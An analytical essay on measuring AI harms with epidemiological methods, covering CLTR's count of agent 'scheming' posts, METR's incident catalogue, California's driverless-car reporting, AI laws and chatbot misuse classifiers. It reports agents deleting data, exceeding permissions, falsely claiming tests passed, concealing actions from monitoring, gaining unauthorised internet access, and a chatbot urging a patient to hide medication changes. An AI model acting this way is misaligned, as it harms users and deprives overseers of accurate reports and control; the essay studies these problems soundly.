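The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose about 1.3-fold. The researchers used these two figures as benchmarks because, if people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour, incidents should have risen at about the same rate as other posts on the subject.

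That comparison corrects for a general increase in talk about AI on X, but not for growth in the use of agents, because most posts about AI may have nothing to do with agents. Suppose, for illustration, that five times as many people use agents at the end of the study as at the beginning, and that the agents misbehave as often per task as before.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
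| Posts about chatbots | 30,000 | 48,000 | 1.6 times |
| Posts about agents | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times |
| All posts on the subject | 31,000 | 53,000 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents (6.5% of posts about agents) | 65 | 325 | 5 times |

The last two rows are almost identical to the real figures, although no agent has become any worse.

The paper's statistical checks do not settle this either. The rise is far too large to be daily chance variation. In a model of the daily counts, growth was about 47% a month. After the researchers allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, their results imply growth of roughly 27% a month, so changes in posting account for only some of the rise. None of the models included a measure of how much people used agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain the increase, and that estimating how prone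 agents are to scheme would require knowing the total number of interactions.

Users may also have learned what to look for and how to document it. The score depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the behaviour. Someone who has seen other people's screenshots go viral may capture the whole exchange instead of describing it, which would raise the score for the same behaviour from two to five. Because three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly five, a small improvement in evidence could push many more over the threshold. The matplotlib and email stories spread in the last month of the study and could have prompted other users to post their own cases, as a public warning prompts doctors to report drug reactions.

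A trend based only on stronger cases would be less sensitive to such changes. According to the scoring model's instructions, scores of seven to nine should be a reliable guide to trends, but only 30 incidents in five months scored that high.

The computer scientist Cal Newport has objected that the rise mainly reflects the popularity of one product. *Can AI “Scheme”?*, Summify's summary of an episode of his podcast, attributes most of the rise to posts about OpenClaw, free software for building AI agents. The summary dates OpenClaw's launch to January 2026 and the paper dates it to November 2025, but either way few people could have posted about it in the first month.

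For Newport's explanation to hold, OpenClaw would have to account for roughly 65% of the last month's incidents. This assumes that incidents involving all other products rose only 1.7-fold, to about 111, leaving 208 for OpenClaw. The paper doesn't break down its incidents by product. It links only three of the 26 incidents in its main list of examples to OpenClaw, but the researchers chose the 26 to illustrate different behaviours, and several do not name a product. Publishing the monthly counts for each product would largely resolve the question. Even if Newport is right, more people were having trouble with agents in March than in October. His objection concerns whether agents had become more likely to misbehave each time someone used one.

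CLTR has continued the count in what it calls an observatory. Recorded incidents reached 10.5 a day in March, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project. They fell to 158 in June, or about five a day, then rose to 306 in July. The rate for the 30 days to 7 August was 11.3 a day, above the March peak. By 9 August the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents in all.

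The use of agents is unlikely to have halved in the spring and doubled again in the summer, so growth in use cannot fully explain these figures. New products, fixes to old ones, viral stories and changes in how the observatory collects posts could all cause such swings. The figures for October to March alone would have suggested a continuing rise, and those for March to June a fading problem.

### The argument about intent

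Other criticism concerns the word "scheming". Newport argues that language models continue a text by guessing the next word and do not plan, so an agent that deletes emails has no hidden aim. In an opinion article, Sify also denies that any AI is scheming and is instead suspicious of the companies that make AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly agree, writing that poor understanding of instructions may explain the most severe cases better than strategy does, and that scheming is difficult to establish in any single incident.

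Some of the evidence for intent is weak. In several of the paper's examples, the agent "admitted" to deception when its user challenged it. These admissions may be sycophancy, since an agent might confess to a motive just because the user suggested it. The paper also advises caution about cases that rely on an agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it produced its answer.

The engineer who lost a database suffers the same loss whether the agent had a goal of its own or misread an instruction, so engineers can report such incidents without resolving this argument. A case could be any incident in which the agent did something the user had forbidden or reported work it had not done. Engineers could check both against the logs and, as in the British Zika study, leave researchers to investigate the cause.

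### METR's catalogue

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeps a smaller and more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contained 44 cases in June 2026. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study.

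The catalogue includes a case only if the agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention and METR has enough detail about what happened. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour but includes misbehaviour that appeared in tests of ability. CLTR tried to exclude all experiments.

METR (2026) scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended. Deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. An AI model then ranks the cases within each tier.

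METR's two scales are more informative than CLTR's single score, which combines the seriousness of the behaviour with the credibility of the evidence. Under CLTR's system, a minor incident with a complete transcript and a serious one with a partial screenshot could both score five. METR's scales would separate an agent that openly exceeded its permissions from one that stayed within them but falsified its results. However, METR warns that public accounts of an incident often contain too little information to grade it easily.

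The catalogue is even less suitable than the posts on X for estimating how common such behaviour is. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 instances of cheating and kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more detail than its competitors, just as medical device makers with many reports may be the most diligent at reporting.

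Applying capture-recapture to the two lists would not help to estimate the total number of cases, because CLTR's posts come mostly from outside users and METR's cases come mainly from developers and testers. The lists could have almost no cases in common, for the same reason that the British schemes for paediatricians and child psychiatrists had none.

### Who posts, and about what

A failure appears in CLTR's data only if the user posts about it on X with an image or a chat link. The search terms listed in the paper are English, so posts in other languages were probably much less likely to be found. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the data to overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent AI in health care, education and government, because X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts.

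This could make agents in general look worse or better than they are. Enthusiasts may give an agent permissions that a bank would never allow, and so see more accidents. But Newport argues, according to StationLM's summary of his podcast, that agents work better in programming than elsewhere, partly because programmers can verify the results. If so, an office worker whose agent manages a calendar or pays invoices may encounter more errors than an engineer and recognise fewer of them.

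People are also more likely to post about a failure that makes a good story. An erased drive is obvious and easy to explain in one screenshot, but few people would share a test that an agent had quietly weakened so that faulty code would pass. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) avoids this problem by examining 20,574 real working sessions, whether or not anyone had posted about them. In about 23% of the failures it identified, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a test had succeeded when it had not. Unlike posts on X, the study has a known total number of sessions against which to count failures, although its developers may not be typical either. In its examples, the developer noticed the false report almost immediately, so errors that nobody noticed could still be missing.

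Engineers at large companies often cannot post because a screenshot might reveal confidential code or an embarrassing failure. The posts therefore probably overrepresent hobbyists, freelancers and founders of small firms. The paper describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud computing business after an agent deleted and rebuilt part of a system, but the full details are not public. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that one AI developer apparently knew about an incident for months before the public did. The two anonymous cases in METR's catalogue suggest that companies will share some incidents if they can do so confidentially.

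News-based databases miss much of what appears on X. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, while CLTR's observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. But serious cases can also go unreported on X. Scientific American describes some from 2026 that were discovered by a government evaluator rather than by users.

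### Behaviour that an agent conceals

Sentinel doctors miss many cases of influenza, but users of AI agents can also miss cases because the agent misleads them. An agent may report that it has finished a task when it has not, which leaves the user no reason to look further. In one of the paper's cases, the chatbot Grok told a user for months that suggested edits to an online encyclopedia were passing through a review process that did not exist. In another, an agent claimed for seven hours to be a different AI model. Both cases became known only because the deception eventually failed.

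Users are therefore likely to discover mainly the incidents that agents hide poorly or not at all. This also affects trends in discovered incidents. If, again with invented numbers, users notice half of all obvious incidents but only 5% of concealed ones, and newer agents conceal more of what they do, the share of incidents that users notice would fall as those agents replace older ones.

| | Older agents | Newer agents |
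|---|---|---|
| Obvious incidents | 800 | 400 |
| Concealed incidents | 200 | 600 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Obvious incidents noticed (50%) | 400 | 200 |
| Concealed incidents noticed (5%) | 10 | 30 |
| All incidents noticed | 410 | 230 |

Users notice 44% fewer incidents, although the agents misbehave as often as before and have become harder to supervise. Concealed incidents make up 60% of all incidents with the newer agents, but only 13% of those that users notice. A fall in posts, like the one between March and June 2026, therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents have improved.

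More lists of incidents would still miss the cases that nobody notices, so someone has to examine the agents' work without waiting for a complaint. Developers can do this on a large scale by monitoring their own systems. An employer could also ask engineers to take a random sample of the tasks its agents have completed and compare the agent's summary of each task with the logs.

Such an audit depends on intact logs. In METR's catalogue, 25 of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. The catalogue is weaker evidence about agents in general, because an agent that had successfully erased its logs would probably not be in it. METR says it cannot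 rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

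## Driverless cars in California and the legal duty to report

METR's catalogue depends partly on what companies choose to share, but the law requires companies that test driverless cars in California to report on their tests. Until April 2026, under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, they had ten days to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about any collision in which a test car damaged property or injured or killed someone. They also had to report each year how many miles their test cars had driven autonomously. Researchers can divide the number of reported collisions by the miles driven to calculate a collision rate.

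### Comparing news reports with official ones

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the news-based AI Incident Database against the official records. The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025. Federal records list 1,352 crashes in California alone since 2021, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Most crashes were too minor to make the news. Nationwide, 218 crashes caused injuries and two people died.

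A database that misses most crashes could still show the trend if it always included the same share of them. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly news-based and official counts from January 2019 to February 2025, which they describe as 85 months, although the dates span only 74. The correlation was 0.123, so the news-based count accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in official collisions. Allowing for late news reports made little difference. The strongest correlation, at a lag of two months, was 0.199, which was still too weak to rule out chance.

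Small numbers explain part of this. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while official collisions reached 22. As an invented example, suppose official collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of five, and reporters cover a random 6% of them. Even though the news would be an unbiased sample, the correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.37, and the real figure was lower than that.

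The two records also cover different cars. The database includes Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise them, and a few incidents outside California. Abraham and colleagues apparently left these in for the statistical comparison.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. They used a formula to assign the phase, based on the size of the month's count and whether counts were rising. The two records had the same phase in 15.3% of months.

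Some labels would match by luck. If one record were in rapid expansion for 20% of months and the other for 30%, they would coincide in about 6% of months even if they were unrelated. Adding up such coincidences for all six phases gives 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

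Perfect agreement would score 1, so the news-based labels revealed almost nothing about the official ones.

The labelling rules made a low score likely. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the formula labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". Companies reported at least one collision every month, so the official record never received that label and those 46 months could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. This is still poor agreement, but much of the mismatch comes from treating a month without a news story as if it were a report of no incidents.

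An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts found three in the database and five in the official record. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three official shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database. The pandemic probably disrupted testing in April 2020. In August 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to halve its fleet after a series of disruptive incidents.

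### Adjusting for delay and distance

An incident may enter the database long after it happens. The average delay for cars was 170 days, though a few very late entries account for much of that. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that half of all incidents appear within about 17 days and three-quarters within about three months. Analysts can use such a curve for nowcasting, which means estimating how many recent incidents have yet to appear. If the database holds three incidents from three months ago, the estimated total is four (3 ÷ 0.75). Nowcasting cannot account for incidents that no reporter ever covers.

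To account for how much the cars were driven, the study divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles in the DMV's records from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month. The study concludes that growing use of the cars, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

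Even a significant fall in incidents per mile would be hard to interpret, because the incident count still came from news reports. If reporters lost interest in minor robotaxi crashes, the rate would fall even if safety had not improved. Officially reported collisions per mile would be a better measure.

The official mileage count, needed to calculate crash rates, was also incomplete. The old rules covered only cars with a testing permit. Waymo, now the state's largest robotaxi company, began regular commercial service in San Francisco in 2023 and drove 61.5 million miles in California from then to the third quarter of 2025. All companies together reported about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo kept filing crash reports that the rules did not clearly require, according to The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, and the DMV declined to say when Waymo was operating under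 which permit.

Suppose a company drives 10 million test miles and has 20 collisions, or two per million miles. The next year its mileage and number of collisions are the same, but it drives eight million of the miles under a commercial permit. If it still reports every collision, the records will show 20 collisions in two million test miles, and its collision rate will seem to have risen fivefold.

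### Whether an expert can do better than the statistics

Abraham and colleagues argue that someone who knows the industry can find information in the database that the statistics don't show. To show this, they set aside the Tesla incidents, concentrated on California and chose three events that marked a large change in how many driverless cars were on the road: the first incident involving one of Google's cars (now Waymo's) in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that marked Cruise's arrival, and the October 2023 crash after which Cruise left the market. They say these events let them identify two of the most important shifts in the data, presumably those of December 2021 and August 2023.

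This is weak evidence. June 2022 is six months from the nearest official shift, and October 2023 is two months from one. With five official shifts in about six years, roughly three-quarters of all months lie within six months of a shift, so dates picked at random would often be as close. The reading also missed three of the five shifts, including the two that the algorithm had found in the same database.

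Abraham and colleagues also had the official figures and knew what had happened to Cruise, so hindsight may have influenced their choices. A fairer test would be to give the database entries to outside experts who had not seen the official record and ask them to date the shifts.

Their reading also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. This rules out the change a regulator most needs to detect, a decline in safety. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider after small rounding errors caused its driving software to shut down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. Knowledge of the industry surely helps in interpreting incident reports, but their study does not measure how much.

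Their second case, deepfakes, has no true denominator. It also lacks an official count like the one for cars, which could reveal that the news was misleading. They estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After adjusting for exposure and for public interest in the subject, they found that the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. The result held when they varied the analysis settings, but that cannot show whether bookmarks track the number of deepfakes people make.

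### How California changed its rules in 2026

New rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 closed the reporting gap between testing and commercial service. Companies with either kind of permit must now send the DMV the crash reports that federal rules require. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives a timetable that includes five-day reports, updates and monthly reports. Companies must also report their mileage, monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial service, and must state when they have had no collisions. California therefore now collects crash counts, mileage as a denominator, and nil returns for the same cars, a combination not available for any other AI system examined so far.

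Collision counts from before and after the change are also not directly comparable. The old rule covered any test collision that damaged property or hurt someone, while the new one follows federal criteria. A rise or fall in reported collisions during 2026 may reflect only the new definition.

The DMV has also stopped collecting reports of disengagements, the occasions when a car's self-driving mode switched off. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these included routine and precautionary interventions and provided no "meaningful safety insights". A company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. Companies must instead report system failures that force a test driver to take over, and cases in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. Previously the DMV learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco officials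 suspected that they heard about only a fraction of these cases, since many cars stopped late at night when few people were around.

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires equally complete records for both. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police reports systematically miss crashes that damage only property. Because driverless-car companies had to report such crashes, a simple comparison with police records would make their cars look more dangerous than they are.

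A legal duty to report does not guarantee an honest report. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the incident before the dragging.

### What AI laws require

Laws written specifically for AI require much less. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital that uses AI to prioritise emergency patients, must monitor how it works. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider (the company that developed the system) and then the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment,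 serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even on the original timetable, the duties would be four months old, which is too recent to judge how fully companies comply.

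| Law | Who must report | What | How fast | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | Deployers immediately; providers within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No requirement to publish |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers only | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No requirement to publish |
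| California's SB 53, from 2026 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not the individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | No requirement to publish |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's two kinds of report go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them. They also found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents or even encouraged voluntary ones. None of these laws pairs incident reports with figures on use, as California's car rules do.

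Most of the professionals who first see harm from AI have no duty to report it under any of these laws. A psychiatrist whose patient has delusions about a chatbot is not the chatbot's deployer, and neither is a pharmacist who hears about a dangerous dose or a judge who finds an invented case. An engineer whose coding agent erases a database is a deployer, but coding agents are not normally high-risk systems under the EU's Act. A hospital's AI scribe is probably not a high-risk system either, so reporting would be voluntary, through networks such as ECRI's. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition of these incidents is too narrow to cover any of these cases.

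A legal duty to report suits driverless cars because the company that must report also operates the car, and the car's sensors record the crash. A chatbot's developer may never learn that a user went to hospital, and stricter reporting deadlines would not help with incidents the developer does not know about.

California's rules for driverless cars give one group of frontline professionals, the police, a formal way to report. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may issue a notice to the company, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. Officers do not have to issue notices, and they do not file reports when they have seen no violations, so the number of notices will depend partly on how alert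 they are. But the notices come from outside the company, so when one describes a collision, the DMV can check whether the company reported it too.

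## What AI developers can count from their own conversation data

Chatbot developers already have the kind of exposure data that California requires from driverless-car companies. They know how many people use their products and how often, and they also have the text of each conversation. There are too many conversations for people to read, so developers use classifiers, AI models that sort conversations into categories such as "possible signs of psychosis", and count how many fall into each.

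### What the published percentages measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how often three kinds of worrying conversation occur. To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote a detailed description of each kind and had outside experts review the descriptions.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
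|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including vaguer signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu reports in *About chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. At that size, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later ones might not be comparable. It appears not to have published newer ones for these categories.

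The percentages measure users' distress, not harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would be ill even if chatbots did not exist, and ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them to see a doctor. An estimate of harm would also need to include how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reports that an update cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but does not give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 50% to 17.5%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

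*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a chatbot's behaviour. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%.

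More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that the model rated "severe" and a human rated "moderate" would count as a match. The small model discarded about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude answers researchers' questions about each conversation. Clio then groups similar answers and describes each group. Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts. Anthropic designed Clio to discover patterns that nobody had thought to look for, but the groups are a poor measure of how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one. Two runs on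 the same data also produce different groups. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories, like the severity scale that Sharma and colleagues used.

### How classifier errors distort a rare-event rate

In October 2026 Anthropic described a classifier that uses little enough compute to run after every response. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. The assessment covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

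Epidemiologists would call the 78% the classifier's sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it flags. Its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag, is 99%. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 78 | 999 | 1,077 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 98,901 | 98,923 |

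About 93% of the flags are false (999 of 1,077), and the share of conversations flagged is more than ten times the true rate of harm. The number of flags is also a poor guide to trends, because it would rise by only 7% if the number of harmful conversations doubled.

The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the estimate by subtracting the expected false alarms and allowing for the missed cases:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

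Here the formula gives (0.01077 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.78 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00077 ÷ 0.77 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. But it works for rare events only if the analyst knows the specificity almost exactly.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| 78% | 0.9% | 0.23% |
| 78% | 1.1% | −0.03% |

An error of 18 percentage points in the sensitivity changes the estimate by less than a third, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible.

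Zhang and colleagues could only compare Claude's assessments with those of a stronger AI classifier, so if both overlook the same conversations, the real sensitivity is below 78%. They were also looking for misuse, such as users asking for help with a cyberattack, so their figures cannot be used to correct an estimate of how many users a chatbot has harmed.

A correction for one model may not suit the next. Anthropic tested four models of different sizes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). At the same false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. If a developer counted only the flags that human reviewers had confirmed, replacing the smallest model with the largest would increase the count sixfold even if misuse stayed the same. This recognition bias is especially likely when a model assesses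 its own conversations, because replacing the model changes both the conversations and the classifier. A developer could reduce the problem by also running one unchanged classifier on a sample of conversations from every model.

The totals also depend on whether developers count conversations or customers. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer. Those violations would dominate a count of conversations, even though they involve only one customer.

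OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It does not say whether it corrected the 0.07% for them. If it did not, wrongly flagging one user in 2,900 would account for half the figure. Frequent users also have more chances to be flagged by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 conversations would flag about 0.2% of people who have 20 conversations a week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often over time, which could raise the weekly share of users flagged even if conversations were no more worrying.

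Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but only if there are few enough to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. A false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 4.8 million false alarms. One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

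### Two figures of 0.07%

Of the 53,974 Danish psychiatric patients, 38 had possible harm from chatbots, which is also 0.07%. OpenAI's logs and the Danish records measure different things, so the matching percentages don't confirm each other.

| | OpenAI | Danish records |
|---|---|---|
| Population | ChatGPT users worldwide | Psychiatric patients in one region, whether or not they used chatbots |
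| Period | One week | Nearly three years |
| Case definition | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Notes compatible with any harm, including self-harm and eating disorders |
| Claim about cause | None | The chatbot may have contributed |

The figures no longer match once they are made more comparable. Delusions were the main problem for only 11 of the Danish patients, or 0.02%. Over three years, OpenAI's figure would still be 0.07% if the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but it would approach 10% if they were different people each week.

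Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is also similar, but it is a share of conversations with a different chatbot. All three numbers are small, and their similarity is a coincidence.

### Linking conversations to outcomes

A developer sees what people type but rarely learns what happens afterwards. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and management decided not to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting. OpenAI would need to know how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody before it could say how well such messages predict violence, even though these ones look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

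*The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients mention that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Unlike the developer, the clinician then sees the illness but not the conversations that may have contributed to it.

A lawsuit can bring conversation records and medical evidence together. *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (吕, 2026) describes one that the parents of a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle filed against OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT advised their daughter, who had epilepsy, on reducing her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctor. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and the autopsy found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest effective concentration. OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier model and that newer ones are better at recognising emergencies. The conversations could not show that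 she had died, but they may explain why she had taken too little of the drug, which the blood test could not. Self-assessment might not have flagged the conversations, because it targets malicious users and she was asking for medical advice.

Few cases reach a court, so researchers need a more routine way to link conversations with outcomes. Patients could export their chat history and donate it to a clinic or research team. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related system in which people report problems with a particular AI product and an administrator looks for patterns. ChatGPT users would attach the transcript to their report. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a regulator.

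User reports can reveal problems that a developer is not looking for. In April 2025, complaints on social media alerted OpenAI to its sycophantic update. OpenAI's investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But people report only what bothers them, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or choices.

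Donated transcripts from patients could reveal some of what these users miss. They could also cover months of conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes some users drifting toward delusions over days or weeks, which separate analysis could miss if no single conversation looks alarming.

Researchers could also use donated transcripts to test a developer's classifier. If 50 patients with confirmed delusions donated theirs and the classifier flagged 30, its sensitivity for such patients would be about 60%. Specificity would be much harder to establish. Even if 3,000 healthy people donated transcripts and the classifier flagged none, researchers could conclude only that the false-positive rate was probably below 0.1%, which is higher than OpenAI's 0.07%.

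### Privacy and researcher access

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot that gave researchers access without donations. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only Clio's descriptions and counts. Privacy experts at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results but failed.

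Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording had distorted them. The process was also slow and expensive.

The same protections prevent anyone from studying outcomes. Anthropic treats linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude as a privacy harm, and a hospital cannot match conversations to a patient without making that link. The tool also drops groups with too few users, which could hide a new and rare harm.

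Patients who donate transcripts can consent to the link, but someone with severe delusions may be unable to. A clinic could wait until the patient recovers, but the sample would then exclude patients who do not recover. Conversations also contain private information about relatives and friends who have not consented. A hospital could run a classifier on its own computers and pass on only a few fixed details, such as when the patient first mentioned a belief and whether the chatbot agreed with it. Some patients may still refuse, perhaps especially those most ashamed of what they wrote.

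### The developer's interest in the result

Developers choose the definitions and thresholds behind their own figures, and they may benefit when those figures are low. In June 2026, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while several US states investigated whether ChatGPT had harmed users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The company had earlier taken part in a study with troubling findings about heavy users, which led safety researchers to suggest prompting people to take breaks. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the suggestion made no progress for months. Their criticism may have been fair, but it also suited a company that wanted people to use its product.

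Still, OpenAI chose to publish estimates that implied more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Sharma and McCain, who were at Anthropic when they wrote their paper, reported that worrying conversations seemed to become more common during 2025. They also published their classification prompts, so outsiders can test the prompts on other conversations.

Outside access offers only a partial check. Anthropic let its research partners publish unflattering findings and limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But it chose groups it already knew, and it ran and paid for the analyses itself.

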